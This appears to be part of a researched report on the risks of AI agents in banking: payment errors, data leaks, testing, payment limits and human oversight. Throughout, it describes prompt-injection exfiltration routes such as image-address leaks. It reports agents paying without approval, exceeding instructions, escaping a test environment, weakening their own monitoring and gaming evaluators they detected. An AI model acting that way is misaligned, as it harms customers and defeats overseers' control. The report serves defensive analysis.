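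Unlike a mistaken payment, a mistaken securities trade gives the firm something of value in return. Suppose an agent buys 10,000 shares instead of 1,000, at £20 each. The price was fair, so the exchange has no reason to cancel the trade, and the firm has to sell 9,000 shares it never wanted. If the price drops 2% first, the firm loses £3,600 plus fees on those £180,000 of shares. It could also make a profit, which might tempt someone not to report the error. Larger orders are riskier because selling a very large holding quickly pushes the price down.

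Cryptocurrency transfers are usually the hardest to recover, since no bank or card network stands between the two sides. An escrow service can provide some protection by holding a payment until the buyer gets what was promised. But agents on one platform had paid each other more than $3 million without escrow or any check on delivery, according to a proposal that Mao and colleagues cite. That figure is unaudited, and it measures money at risk rather than losses.

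### Which losses are confirmed

The blockchain recorded the Lobstar Wilde transfer, so it definitely happened, but the size of the loss is less certain. Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) valued the tokens at $441,788, while Sikder valued them at about $250,000. The recipient sold part of them for about $40,000. Nobody could have sold 5% of the supply of such a thinly traded token at the market price. HodlFM, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that the total value of all LOBSTAR tokens fell to around $600,000 after the sale before recovering to more than $8 million.

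The agent had also received the tokens for free. Publicity from the mistake increased trading, which earned the agent fees, and Pash reported that the agent's wallet later held more than $300,000. The $450,000 in the title of Pash's post is therefore a paper value. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) cites a trading bot's $250,000 transfer, apparently the same one, to warn that users are responsible for such mistakes.

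The October reports of agents exceeding customers' instructions in American bank accounts are more relevant to ordinary customers but less specific. EconoTimes' *Axios Reports AI Agents Reached U.S. Bank Accounts, Sometimes Beyond Instructions* also covered them. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* reported that banks also detected agents attempting transactions that broke the banks' policies. An attempted transaction isn't a loss, and the customer may have asked for exactly the transaction that broke the policy. The deleted experiment and the invented result are well documented, but they come from research tests in which no customer had money at stake.

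No bank has publicly disclosed a loss from an AI agent's mistaken payment or trade. This is only weak evidence that such losses are rare. Banks seldom publish small payment errors, and an agent's wrong refund would probably be counted in the same totals as a clerk's. Few banks let agents work unsupervised, so staff may also have stopped some bad payments. There is even less evidence about securities trades, because the FSB found little sign of fully autonomous trading.

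## How agents leak customer and bank data

An agent can leak data without an attacker or a fault in the bank's software, because much of its work is passing information on. Although a bank can sometimes recover a mistaken payment, it can't take back information once someone has read it.

### The routes out

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) lists seven channels through which agents can expose data: final replies, messages to other agents, details sent to tools, results tools return, memory, logs and saved files. The hypothetical refund agent could leak data through most of them.

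Suppose a customer emails her bank to complain that a shop charged her twice, and copies in the shop. The bank's agent replies to everyone and explains that the double charge has left her £12 overdrawn. Although she is entitled to that information, the reply also discloses it to the shop.

An agent can leak data through a tool call without anyone sending a message. For example, an agent checking a shop's returns policy might include the customer's name and purchase in a web search, which reveals both to the search company. Data can also leak through a web address. *MATRA* (2026), a risk assessment of an agent built on the OpenClaw software, describes an attack in which the agent puts customer records into the address of an image. When the messaging app displays the agent's reply, it automatically loads the image, which sends the records to the attacker.

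An agent that keeps notes between cases can reveal one customer's details to another. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) explains that an agent stores whatever helps with its tasks and has no mechanism for telling which information is safe to share. The refund agent might note that a shop's double charge left Mrs Ahmed overdrawn, then mention her to the next customer who complains about that shop.

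Logs are harder to do without, because staff need them to investigate bad refunds. But a log of every tool call and result contains a copy of every record the agent has read. Engineers who have no access to customers' accounts may be able to read the log, and the copy may remain after the original is deleted.

If a supplier runs the model on its own computers, data leaves the bank even when everything works as planned. Each time the agent chooses what to do next, the bank's software sends the model the whole block of text, so the supplier receives the customer's transactions again. Passing work to another agent can also spread data. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe a healthcare agent that sent a harmless appointment confirmation but gave a second agent the patient's complete medical record.

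### Why access rules are not enough

Access rules determine whether a program may open a record, but not what it may repeat afterwards, which depends on who receives the information. This point comes from the theory of contextual integrity. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of medical data, which a patient may expect to share with a doctor but not with a bank's loan officer.

A refund agent has to read a customer's transactions to find a double charge. It may discuss all of them with her, but it should tell the shop only the date and amount of the disputed payment. It has the same permission to read the records in both conversations. If each search had to carry the customer's identity as well as the agent's, the agent would be kept out of other people's records, but it could still tell the shop too much about her. *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) points out that a bank's agent must therefore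 decide "request by request" what to release.

An agent can also disclose sensitive information that no single record contains, by combining the results of several tools. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) tested whether agents do this. In one background check, Qwen3-32B inferred that a marker in a person's record referred to custody and a court outcome, and included this in its answer though the task didn't require it. GPT-5.4 had the same evidence but left the inference out. A bank's agent could similarly infer an illness from payments to a clinic and a pharmacy. A rule that blocks fields labelled "health" wouldn't catch this, because the bank has no such field.

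### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

The best-known description of how an attacker can exploit an agent to steal data is *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). He warned against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker can write text that instructs it to collect the data and send it out. If any one is missing, the attacker has nothing to steal, no way to instruct the agent or no way to receive the data.

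The refund agent has all three, because it reads strangers' emails, searches account records and can email any address. Its refund tool may also leak data. If the agent can write the payment reference, it could put a customer's details there and send an attacker a few pence.

Removing any of the three would make the service worse.

| What the bank removes | How the refund agent would work | Cost to the service |
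|---|---|---|
| Private data | It could explain the refund rules but not look up transactions | It couldn't tell a double charge from a temporary hold, so staff would have to decide every refund |
| Untrusted content | Customers would pick a charge and a reason from a list in the bank's app, and the agent would not see text written by shops or other payers | Staff would have to handle attachments and unusual complaints |
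| A way out | It would draft replies for staff to check and send, and could pay only the account that was charged | At one minute each, 2,000 replies would take staff about 33 hours a day |

The easiest safeguard is probably to let the agent send replies only to the customer's registered address, rather than block outgoing messages entirely. A dishonest customer could still ask for other people's data and receive it at his own address, so the bank also needs to limit the agent's access in each case to that customer's records.

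*MATRA* reached a similar conclusion about an agent that handles customers' emails. Blocking its code from accessing the network was not enough, because its messaging tool ran elsewhere and could still send data out. A list of permitted recipients and a filter that removed suspicious web addresses from replies reduced the estimated risk of a leak from high to moderate. The risk of injection stayed high because the agent has to read customers' emails. These risk levels are analysts' ratings, not measured rates, but they are consistent with what has happened to real products. Willison lists more than a dozen products that researchers had attacked in this way. The suppliers fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave.

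### How often agents leak in tests

Removing one of the three protects against thieves, but agents also overshare when nobody is attacking them. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 office tasks in simulated applications such as email, calendars and PayPal. None of the tasks required the agent to disclose protected information, but in one, a recruiter asked for an update on a job candidate and the agent sent the hiring manager details of the candidate's background check. A language model compared each agent's outgoing messages with a list of what the agent should have withheld. The table gives results for seven of the agents, each a combination of a model and the software that runs it.

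| Agent | Tasks completed | Tasks with a leak in one run | Tasks with a leak in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI Agents SDK | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Google ADK | 95.4% | 79.3% | 96.4% |
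| Kimi K3 in OpenClaw | 98.2% | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

These rates are much higher than a bank should expect in everyday use, because Guo and colleagues worded the tasks to encourage oversharing, for example by asking for a self-contained briefing, and kept only those on which another agent had already leaked something. The differences between agents are more informative. Claude Opus 5 leaked on about a third more tasks in OpenClaw than in Claude Code, so a bank needs to test the whole agent and not just choose a model that leaks less.

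Leaks also tended to recur on the same tasks. If each run had an independent 32.5% chance of a leak, 86% of tasks would have at least one leak in five runs, but only 46% did. A bank that runs its own typical tasks several times therefore has a fair chance of finding the ones that lead to leaks.

Agents protected the most recognisable secrets best. On average, the 12 agents leaked 17.1% of the protected credit card details and 29.4% of the Social Security numbers, but 84.7% of personal preferences. Banks hold a lot of information that is less obviously sensitive, such as where a customer shops and whom she pays.

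*Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in an earlier experiment with an attacker. The researchers used a fictitious banking agent and planted text telling it to email the customer's details to a stranger. The attacks succeeded about 20% of the time across 16 tasks and about 15% across a wider set of 48. All but one of the models always refused when the attacker asked only for a password, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 93% of the time when the attacker asked for a balance and an address. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones resist such crude injections far better, so these rates are now mainly of historical interest.

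*FraudBench*, from August 2026, tests a situation closer to what banks face now. A language model played dishonest callers who tried to talk a simulated bank's agent into breaking its rules. The agent had 17 tools and a library of 698 policy documents. Of the nine tasks about extracting data, Nemotron-3 Ultra and Gemini 3.6 Flash each handled eight safely, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite seven and gpt-oss-120b five. Some of the four models' eight failures may not have been leaks, because an agent could also fail by not recognising the fraud or by passing the case to staff with the wrong reason.

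Nine tasks with one attempt each are too few to rank the models. *FraudBench* also had no honest callers, so a needlessly strict agent could have scored well. Pai and Xian also gave the agents the relevant policy documents in these tests. When Gemini 3.6 Flash had to find the documents itself, its score across all kinds of fraud dropped from 64.5% to 51.0%.

Checking only the final replies would miss many leaks. El Yagoubi and colleagues ran 1,000 scenarios, a quarter of them financial, on five older models such as GPT-4o. When several agents worked together, 27.2% of runs leaked data in the final reply and 68.8% in messages between agents. In about 42% of runs, data leaked through those messages or shared memory but not through the final reply. The researchers used a strict definition of a leak, which included any field that one agent passed to another without needing to. Such a transfer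 inside a bank may harm nobody, but it puts the data in more logs and within reach of more software.

### Disclosures outside the laboratory

In the best-documented recent disclosure at a bank, an employee, not an agent, leaked the data. Community Bank, an American bank, learned on 5 May 2026 that someone had used an unauthorised AI application to process customers' information, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Pape (2026) reported in *A bank breaks its silence on its shadow-AI breach* that an employee had uploaded the data, and that the bank says it contacted the application's vendor before a model could train on the data. The data included names, Social Security numbers and dates of birth. The bank's parent company, CB Financial Services (2026), did not state the number of records in its filing, but it judged the incident material because of the volume and sensitivity of the data.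 An agent with a file-upload tool could transfer data to a supplier in the same way.

A leak in accounting software was closer to an agent's own mistake. When a customer asked Sage Copilot, an AI assistant, for a list of recent invoices, the response included data from other customers' accounts, according to a source quoted by Futurism. Sage took the assistant offline for several hours. The company said the fault had shown "unrelated business information" to a "very small number of customers", but did not say how many records were involved.

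Ordinary software can expose data in much the same way. According to Cyber Daily, Plaid, which connects apps to bank accounts, warned that people with reassigned phone numbers might have seen the previous owners' details, possibly including bank account numbers. Plaid blamed a technical fault, and no AI agent was involved, so a bank that monitored only its agents would miss leaks like this one.

### Comparing the remedies

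Giving the agent fewer data fields is the most reliable remedy, because data that never enters the block of text can't leak through a reply, a search, a note or the supplier. Agents often get more fields than they need. In *AgentLeak*, the typical scenario gave agents 29 sensitive fields when the task needed three. The refund agent's search tool could return only the charges from the shop in question, without the balance, address or other data. Some complaints would then need a second search or a member of staff, and the agent could still send the remaining fields to the wrong person.

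Separate memory for each customer effectively blocks a narrower route. *PiSAs* (2026), a test of agents that serve several users, found that information appeared where it shouldn't have in 10.1% of cases with private memory and 36.5% with a mixture of private and shared memory. Privacy instructions did not eliminate the leaks from the shared part. However, sharing made the agents' work more complete. The refund agent could keep some of that benefit by sharing notes about shops but not about people, provided that ordinary software rejects any note containing a customer's details.

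The memory software has to keep each group's notes separate. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a service that identified each agent correctly but checked only which organisation it belonged to. An agent could therefore read another group's notes within the same organisation, even though the service's rules prohibited it. After a repair in May 2026, all 36 further attempts to do this failed.

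If a bank has to share some memory, labelling each entry with its owner helps. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) filled a shared memory with 763 past logins to simulated apps. The memory returned another user's login for 84.7% of the apps that the tasks required, although the agents rarely used one. In a harsher test, the memory contained only someone else's login and presented it as the user's own. Agents misused it in 92 of 305 runs, but in only one of 305 when the entry named its real owner. Labels are a weaker protection than separation, because the agents can still see the login.

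Checks on outgoing messages can catch leaks that the other remedies miss, but simple checks miss most leaks. El Yagoubi and colleagues tested two checkers on 1,000 samples of text. Software that looked for names and familiar formats, such as card numbers, found 18% of leaks and wrongly flagged 0.2% of harmless text. Adding a language model that could recognise paraphrases raised the share of leaks found to 93.4% and the share of harmless text flagged to 4.8%. If 20 of the refund agent's 2,000 daily replies contained a leak and both checkers performed as they did in the test, the simple checker would catch about four leaks and raise four false alarms. The checker with the language model would catch about 19 leaks and raise 95 false alarms, which staff would have to review before those customers got an answer.

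A determined attacker can look for messages that get past the checker. Willison is "deeply suspicious" of products that claim to stop 95% of attacks, because in web security that is a failing grade. In *Conversations Risk Detection LLMs in Financial Agents via Multi-Stage Generative Rollout*, Jiang and Wu (2026) tested a checker designed for financial conversations on unsafe dialogue of all kinds, and it let 9.1% of attacks through. Checking replies also won't catch leaks through web searches, logs or messages to other agents unless the bank checks those too.

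A supplier contract can limit what happens to data after an agent sends it, though it can't stop the agent from sending it. The contract can forbid the supplier to train models on customers' records, set a date for deleting those records, restrict which staff and subcontractors may read them, and require prompt notice of a breach. To know whether the supplier complies, the bank has to rely largely on the supplier's word and on audits. A contract also doesn't cover an application that an employee chose without telling anyone. Community Bank had to contact the vendor after customers' data had already been uploaded outside the bank.

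## Testing an agent before it handles money

A bank can find many of these faults before they affect a customer, but a test that checks only the final result will miss some of the worst. The FSB's June draft calls assessing agents "a live area of research". One difficulty is that a bank has to judge whether an agent acted appropriately as well as whether it achieved its objective.

### Judging the actions as well as the result

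*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four models on 50 tasks at two simulated banks, with eight attempts at each task. In one attempt, Gemini 4 Argon saw that its request for approval was still pending and transferred $51,800 anyway, although it had permission to transfer only $43,650. In another attempt at the same task, it waited for approval and then transferred the same amount. A test that compared only the amounts transferred would score both attempts the same.

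Rupawalla audited nine tasks for this kind of failure. In 41 of the 255 attempts in which the agent made a payment, it paid without approval or paid a different amount from the one approved. Gemini did so in 17 of 64 attempts and Grok 4.7 in none of 67. Both models had the same success rate, 36.5%, on the 25 tasks that included these nine, so a bank that compared only success rates would miss this difference.

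Correct totals can also hide errors. One task was to divide $40,000 among three partners. Gemini and Grok paid out exactly $40,000 in all 16 attempts but got the shares wrong in 15. In another task, which resembles the refund agent's work, the agents had to credit a customer for two returns and collect the processing fees. In 27 of 32 attempts, they subtracted the fees from the credits and then charged the fees again. Each step looks reasonable alone, but together they left the customer $344.20 short in most of these attempts.

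An agent can also make the right decision and then not carry it out. On the 25 single-assignment tasks, the agents made the right main decision in 574 attempts but left required actions undone in 173 of them.

A test of the invented bank's refund agent should therefore check that it searched only the complaining customer's records, looked for a reversal by the shop, refunded the customer only once and disclosed nothing unnecessary in its reply. The test should not require one sequence of steps, because several may be acceptable. For example, an agent that owes a customer $204 can pay it as one credit or two.

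### Succeeding every time

An agent that succeeds at a task once may fail on the next attempt. Researchers measure this consistency with pass^*k*, the chance that an agent succeeds on all *k* attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, pass^*k* equals *p*^*k*, so an agent that succeeds 90% of the time has only a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. A similarly named measure, pass@*k*, is the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts. It suits programming tasks where a person can run an agent several times and keep the best result, but it doesn't suit payments, because a bank can't discard the ones that went wrong.

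To estimate pass^*k*, Rupawalla took all possible groups of *k* from the eight attempts at each task, calculated the share in which every attempt succeeded, and averaged this across tasks. If an agent succeeded in six of eight attempts, 15 of the 28 possible pairs contain two successes, so its pass^2 on that task is 54%. Its pass^4 is 21% and its pass^8 is zero.

The table shows how much lower reliability was than average success. An attempt succeeded only if it met every requirement. In conversational tasks, a simulated bank employee supplied information, approved actions and sometimes changed the instructions.

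| Model | Single assignment: average success | Single assignment: tasks passed all eight times | Conversation: average success | Conversation: tasks passed all eight times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55.0% | 32% | 42.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.0% | 24% | 44.0% | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 38.5% | 0% | 36.5% | 4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 34.0% | 4% | 36.5% | 0% |

Gemini succeeded at least once on 19 of the 25 single assignments but did not succeed eight times on any of them. A bank manager who watched one demonstration of each assignment could have seen any of those 19 succeed.

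Sol's results are more encouraging because its successes were concentrated in certain tasks. It passed all eight attempts on eight of the 25 tasks (32%), never passed five, and was inconsistent on the other 12. If it had a 55% chance on every task, it would pass all eight attempts less than 1% of the time. A bank may therefore be able to find some kinds of work that an agent does reliably and limit it to those. But eight successes are weak evidence of reliability, since an agent that fails nearly a third of the time would pass all eight attempts about 5% of the time.

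### The order of testing

The FSB generally prefers firms to decide what counts as acceptable performance before they see the test results, though it acknowledges that this may be harder for agents. Otherwise, a team that has spent a year building an agent may be tempted to excuse poor results. One large bank in the FSB's case studies postponed a new trading model because it didn't consistently outperform the existing one and its training data didn't represent the data it would process in use.

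The invented bank might set these rules for its refund agent.

| Stage | What the bank does | What stops progress |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the systems | Connects the agent to copied software, invented customers and fake money | The agent can reach a real account, or the log omits a tool call |
| Ordinary cases | Runs 3,000 different complaints with known answers | Any wrong refund |
| Rare cases | Runs 300 examples of each unusual kind | Any wrong refund, in which case staff keep handling that kind |
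| Hostile cases | Hires testers to steal money and data from the copy | Any successful theft |
| Proposals only | Gives the agent live requests, but staff decide and pay | Any proposal to pay the wrong person, or more wrong amounts than the bank's limit |
| Limited launch | Lets the agent pay 100 refunds a day of up to £50 each | Any payment to the wrong person, or an error that staff can't explain |

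The test copy of the bank's systems needs to reproduce their faults as well as their functions. For example, if the copy's payment software always responds immediately, the bank won't discover that the agent pays twice after a timeout. The copy should also contain no working credentials, because an agent could escape from it, as OpenAI's agents did from a test environment in July.

The test also has to be realistic because agents sometimes detect that they are being tested. In an early run of Bank-World, Gemini split a credit into two payments because "the evaluator must see two DEPOSIT transactions, and not one". Another agent described an email as "likely planted". A bank should be cautious about good results from an obviously artificial test, although neither remark proves that the agent would have treated real customers worse. Rupawalla removed some of the clues and ran further trials.

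The bank can draw ordinary test cases from past complaints, with the customers' details changed. Staff should recheck the old decisions first, because some will have been wrong. If the agent fails and engineers change its instructions, the bank needs new complaints for the next round. The engineers will have adjusted the agent to pass the old ones, so retesting it on those would reveal little about how it handles other cases.

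Rare cases need their own testing stage because a random sample contains so few of them. If one complaint in 1,000 concerns a customer who has died, a random sample of 3,000 will include about three. An agent that mishandles 63% of such complaints would get all three right about one time in 20. If the agent handled 300 such complaints without error, the bank could be reasonably confident that it fails on fewer than 1% of them.

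In the hostile stage, testers try to make the agent break its rules, for example by using hidden instructions like those in benchmarks such as AgentDojo. The FSB also suggests testing, before and after launch, how an agent behaves with other agents. For example, testers could have a customer's agent argue with the refund agent for 50 messages.

Once the agent starts making proposals on live requests, it will receive complaints that nobody thought to include in the tests. Staff should decide each request before they see the agent's proposal, or they may just agree with it. But the bank can't test what the agent does after a payment at this stage, because the agent doesn't make any payments yet. The bank can test that only in the limited launch, which would take 30 working days to reach 3,000 refunds at 100 a day. Even then, the bank would have learned little about £500 refunds, which may involve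 different shops and more complicated disputes.

British firms can also get help from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Its *AI in financial services* (2026, updated 1 December) gives examples of good and poor practice, drawn partly from two of the regulator's AI schemes, AI Live Testing and the Supercharged Sandbox.

### What 3,000 clean tests establish

If an agent fails on a proportion *p* of requests, the chance that it passes all of *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

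With 3,000 clean tests, the bound is about 0.1%. The refund agent handles 2,000 requests a day, so the tests can't rule out two failures a day. The agent may well be much better than that. To lower the bound to one failure in a five-day week, the bank would need 30,000 clean tests, equal to three weeks of requests.

Stopping at the first failure also rejects some good agents. An agent that makes one error in 10,000 requests has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 tests. The bank could instead run about 4,750 tests and allow one failure, which gives the same upper bound on the error rate. That agent would then pass 92% of the time. The bank has to choose this rule before it starts, because running extra tests only after a failure weakens the guarantee.

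The calculation also requires the tests to be independent. If the bank runs 30 complaints 100 times each, it still learns little about other complaints. Rupawalla therefore kept each task's eight attempts together when estimating uncertainty. Sol's 55% success rate came from 200 attempts, which would give a 95% interval of roughly 48% to 62% if they were independent. With the attempts grouped by task, the interval was 39.5% to 70.0%.

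Nor does a clean run rule out a shared fault that appears after launch, such as a tool that starts returning prices in pence.

### Attackers choose their requests

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the test requests represent those the agent will receive. An attacker breaks this assumption by looking for requests on which the agent fails. Suppose the refund agent always accepts one wording of a forged approval. No honest customer would write it, so 3,000 past complaints would almost certainly not include it, and the agent could pass them all. A thief who discovered the wording could send it 500 times in a day, and it would work every time.

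Adding attacks to the sample doesn't solve this. If testers make 3,000 attempts and all fail, the bank can apply the rule only to those testers and the methods they used, and a thief may have better methods. In the hostile stage, one successful attack is therefore more informative than the average success rate, because a thief needs only one method that works.

The same caution applies to the results of *FraudBench*, in which dishonest callers try to manipulate a simulated bank's agent. Pai and Xian found that four agents handled between 49% and 65% of its 107 scenarios safely, with one attempt at each. Pai and Xian wrote the scenarios to be difficult, so these results don't mean that about half of dishonest callers would defraud a real bank. In ten scenarios, the request breaks only one rule, for example by asking for a withdrawal limit that is $10 too high.

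Other scenarios depend on something the caller said earlier. In one, he admits that the money in his account is another party's payroll, then asks to move it between his own accounts. Without that admission, the transfer would be acceptable. A bank that tests each request separately would miss this, so its hostile test cases should include whole conversations. Pai and Xian's agents were especially weak against money mules, people who move stolen money through their own accounts.

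### How other benchmarks measure success

The most widely used customer-service tests for agents belong to the τ-bench family, which began with simulated shops and airlines. *τ-Knowledge* (March 2026) added a bank. Its agents have to help a simulated customer while finding the rules in a library of policy documents, and some of the tools they need are mentioned only in those documents. *FraudBench* later reused the library.

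*Learning on the Job* (2026) reports that the best published success rate on the banking tasks was about 25% on a single attempt. It rose to about 40% when researchers gave the agent the essential documents at the start. Finding the right rule was evidently a large part of the difficulty, but agents given the documents still failed most of the time. These results are from older models, and current ones may do considerably better.

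The banking tasks count as successful when the final database matches an answer calculated in advance. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) explains that the original τ-bench also checks whether the agent's replies include certain information, by searching them for set pieces of text. Neither check would catch an agent that looked through a stranger's account before reaching the right answer, because reading leaves the database unchanged.

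τ-bench's long conversations make it useful for studying how consistent agents are and how their errors build up, which is one reason *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) used it. But small differences in score deserve little weight. *J-tau* (2026) reports that some tasks are impossible or have no single right answer, even after revisions, and that the method of combining scores overestimates some models.

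Language models usually play the customers in these tests, and *Lost in Simulation* concludes that they are unreliable substitutes for people. A real customer may send contradictory emails or forget which shop she is complaining about. Language models often mark the tests too. GPT-6.1 Sol marked part of Bank-World, including its own attempts, which it could have favoured. However, Claude Opus 5.5 marked the same attempts and agreed with about 98% of its verdicts on whether an attempt fully succeeded. Rupawalla cautions that two models can agree and both be wrong.

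Success rates also don't measure the size of the damage. In a Bank-World task about equipment loans, 31 of 32 attempts failed because the agent overwrote part of an earlier review note. In five of those, Opus also overpaid the suppliers by $21,320. All 31 count equally as failures, although the overpayment is much worse for a bank than losing part of a note.

Most of Bank-World's tasks, which include commercial loans, collateral and trusts, are harder than checking for a double charge, so Sol's 55% does not predict how the refund agent would perform. Rupawalla concludes that agents should not yet do financial work unsupervised, and the results support this for complicated tasks like the ones tested. A bank's own trials would be better evidence for a narrow job with simple rules. These benchmarks also do not cover a fault that affects hundreds of requests at once, or the effects of many agents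 acting together, which researchers study in simulated markets.

### Testing again after the model changes

If an agent passes all 3,000 tests, the result applies only to the model, instructions, tools and permissions used in those tests. If the supplier replaces the model, the bank can no longer rely on the 0.1% bound, even if the new model is better on average. The FSB's draft advises firms to adjust their testing after changes to a model, its data or outside conditions. For example, a new kind of refund scam could make the old tests unrepresentative even if the agent stays the same.

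Repeating every stage for each small update would be slow. The bank could start with 500 cases, which would have a more than 99% chance of revealing a fault that affects 1% of requests, but only about a 39% chance of revealing one that affects 0.1%. A clean result would therefore not justify an immediate return to full volume. The agent could go back to making proposals while the bank ran the larger test.

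The bank can save some work by running the old and new models on the same requests and having staff examine only the cases where their actions differ. The FSB calls a new model tested in this way a challenger. But staff will miss any mistake that both models make, so they should also check a random sample of the cases where the two agree.

All this assumes the bank knows about the change. Some banks in the FSB's case studies read suppliers' release notes to look for new AI features they haven't approved. The refund agent's bank could also run the same 100 cases through the copied systems every morning. If an unannounced update caused errors in 5% of cases, this check would have a 99% chance of catching at least one error the first time it ran. But if the update came at noon, the agent would still pay refunds using an untested model until the next morning.

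The FSB's final report in October kept regular testing and monitoring among its 12 voluntary practices, according to DIGIT. The draft says a firm may have to update, rebuild or retire an agent if the results are poor. For milder concerns, it suggests monitoring the agent more closely or restricting it to lower-risk work. The refund agent, for example, could be limited to returning money to accounts at its own bank.

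## Setting limits, human approval and a way to stop

Even after 3,000 tests without an error, the hypothetical bank's refund agent could still issue two wrong refunds a day, and no test can rule out a fault that appears after launch. A bank therefore also needs controls that work when the model is wrong. Banks already apply most of these controls to clerks and scripts, though an agent that chooses its own steps demands more of them.

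### From identity to reconciliation

Each agent needs its own identity, because a bank can't restrict or stop an agent it can't tell apart from its other users. The FSB's June draft suggests giving every agent a documented identifier. The bank's records should link that identifier to the model version and instructions the agent is using, and to a named person responsible for it. If refunds start going wrong on Tuesday, an investigator can see that the instructions changed on Monday and contact the person responsible.

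Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to a clerk. A clerk's permissions can stay the same for years, but the refund agent moves to a new customer's case every 14 seconds. The FSB recommends "dynamic" access management for agents, in which software grants and withdraws permissions in real time according to the context. A simple version is an access token that expires when the case closes. The agent should also be unable to change its own permissions or limits, because it might otherwise remove a limit that stops it from finishing a task.

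The payment system should enforce the limits on money. The refund agent's £500 limit applies to each refund, so an agent blocked from sending £700 might send £350 twice. To prevent this, the payment system has to apply the limit to the total refunded in a case. A limit per recipient would stop a thief from collecting a hundred small refunds in one account.

The FSB suggests human approval or dual authorisation for payments above a certain value. Dual authorisation means that two parties must approve a payment. The second approval adds little if it comes from another agent running on the same model, or from a person who reads only the first agent's summary. The approver needs to see the bank's own list of transactions. Approval should also cover one exact amount and one account, and the payment software should reject anything else. In Rupawalla's tests at two simulated banks, agents sometimes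 paid a different amount from the one approved, which this check would have blocked.

A stricter option in the FSB's draft is to give agents no direct access to payment systems, so a person has to make each payment. This suits an agent that prepares five large transfers a day. With the refund agent, staff would have to do much of the work the bank wanted to automate.

The bank also needs a record of what the agent did. The FSB suggests documenting the agent's reasoning at each decision, the data and tools it used, and the outcome, including what the agent counted as success. That last item could expose an agent that closes complaints because customers have stopped replying. The reasoning is weaker evidence than the tool calls, because a model can write a plausible explanation that doesn't match what it did. The software around the model should therefore write the log. It should also keep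 the log where the agent can't edit it, because agents have sometimes weakened their own monitoring, as ABC News reported in October 2026.

A stop control halts the agent or reduces what it may do. Reconciliation should run routinely, and also after a stop to establish what the agent did beforehand. Ordinary code compares the refund cases, the approvals and the payments that left the bank. It can find a case with two payments, a payment with no case, or a refund sent to an account other than the one the shop charged. But if a customer lied about a parcel and the agent accepted her claim, all the records will match and the refund will still be wrong.

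### Choosing limits for the refund agent

At two minutes each, checking all 2,000 of the hypothetical agent's daily requests would take staff about 67 hours, so the bank might check only those above £200. If these make up 5% of requests, checking them would take 3.3 hours. However, during a two-hour fault, the agent could still send 500 refunds of up to £200 each, or up to £100,000 in total, without anyone's approval.

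An hourly cap on total payments limits this loss. The agent normally pays out £10,000 an hour, so a cap of £15,000 leaves some room for busy periods and keeps the two-hour loss to at most £30,000.

| Control | Staff time for routine checks | Most the agent could send in a two-hour fault without approval |
|---|---|---|
| £500 limit per refund | None | £250,000 |
| Approval of every refund | 67 hours a day | Nothing, but reviewers may approve wrong refunds |
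| Approval above £200 | 3.3 hours a day | £100,000 |
| Approval above £200 and a £15,000 hourly cap | 3.3 hours a day | £30,000 |

The £30,000 figure holds only if the cap applies to any 60-minute period. If the cap instead resets on the hour, a two-hour fault can draw on three hours' allowances. For example, a fault that starts at 9:18 could send £12,000 before 10:00, £15,000 in the next hour and another £15,000 by 11:18, for a total of £42,000.

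The bank could tighten the cap by applying it only to refunds that nobody reviews. If the refunds above £200 average £300, they make up £30,000 of the £80,000 the agent pays out each day. The remaining £50,000 comes to £6,250 an hour, so a cap of £9,000 an hour would leave proportionally almost as much room above normal payouts and would limit the two-hour loss to £18,000.

Caps work best against sudden faults. A thief who knows about the £15,000 hourly cap could take the unused £5,000 each hour in 25 refunds of £200, and collect £40,000 in a day without triggering the cap or the approval rule. A daily cap of £90,000 would reduce that to about £10,000. A fault that sends the right amounts to the wrong accounts wouldn't trigger either cap, so the bank still needs reconciliation.

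A cap will also delay some valid refunds. If a large shop charged 400 customers £40 twice and they all complained within an hour, the agent would have to refund £16,000 on top of the usual £10,000. With the original £15,000 cap, £11,000 of valid refunds would have to wait. The payment system should send these to staff instead of rejecting them, but 275 refunds of £40 each would take about nine hours to check. Managers may then want to raise the cap, which is safer if a second person must agree and the higher cap expires at the end of the day.

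The approval queue can fail in a similar way. Staff normally spend 25 minutes of each hour checking large refunds. If a fault raised every refund above £200, they would have more than eight hours of checking to do each hour. They would either fall behind or start approving refunds while barely checking them. The bank should therefore stop the agent if the queue suddenly jumps, not just ask staff to work faster.

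### Six forms of human oversight

The FSB's draft lists six common forms of human oversight. A bank can combine them, and their weaknesses differ.

| Form | What people do | How the refund agent's bank could use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve every decision | Check each refund before payment | Slow, and reviewers may approve too easily |
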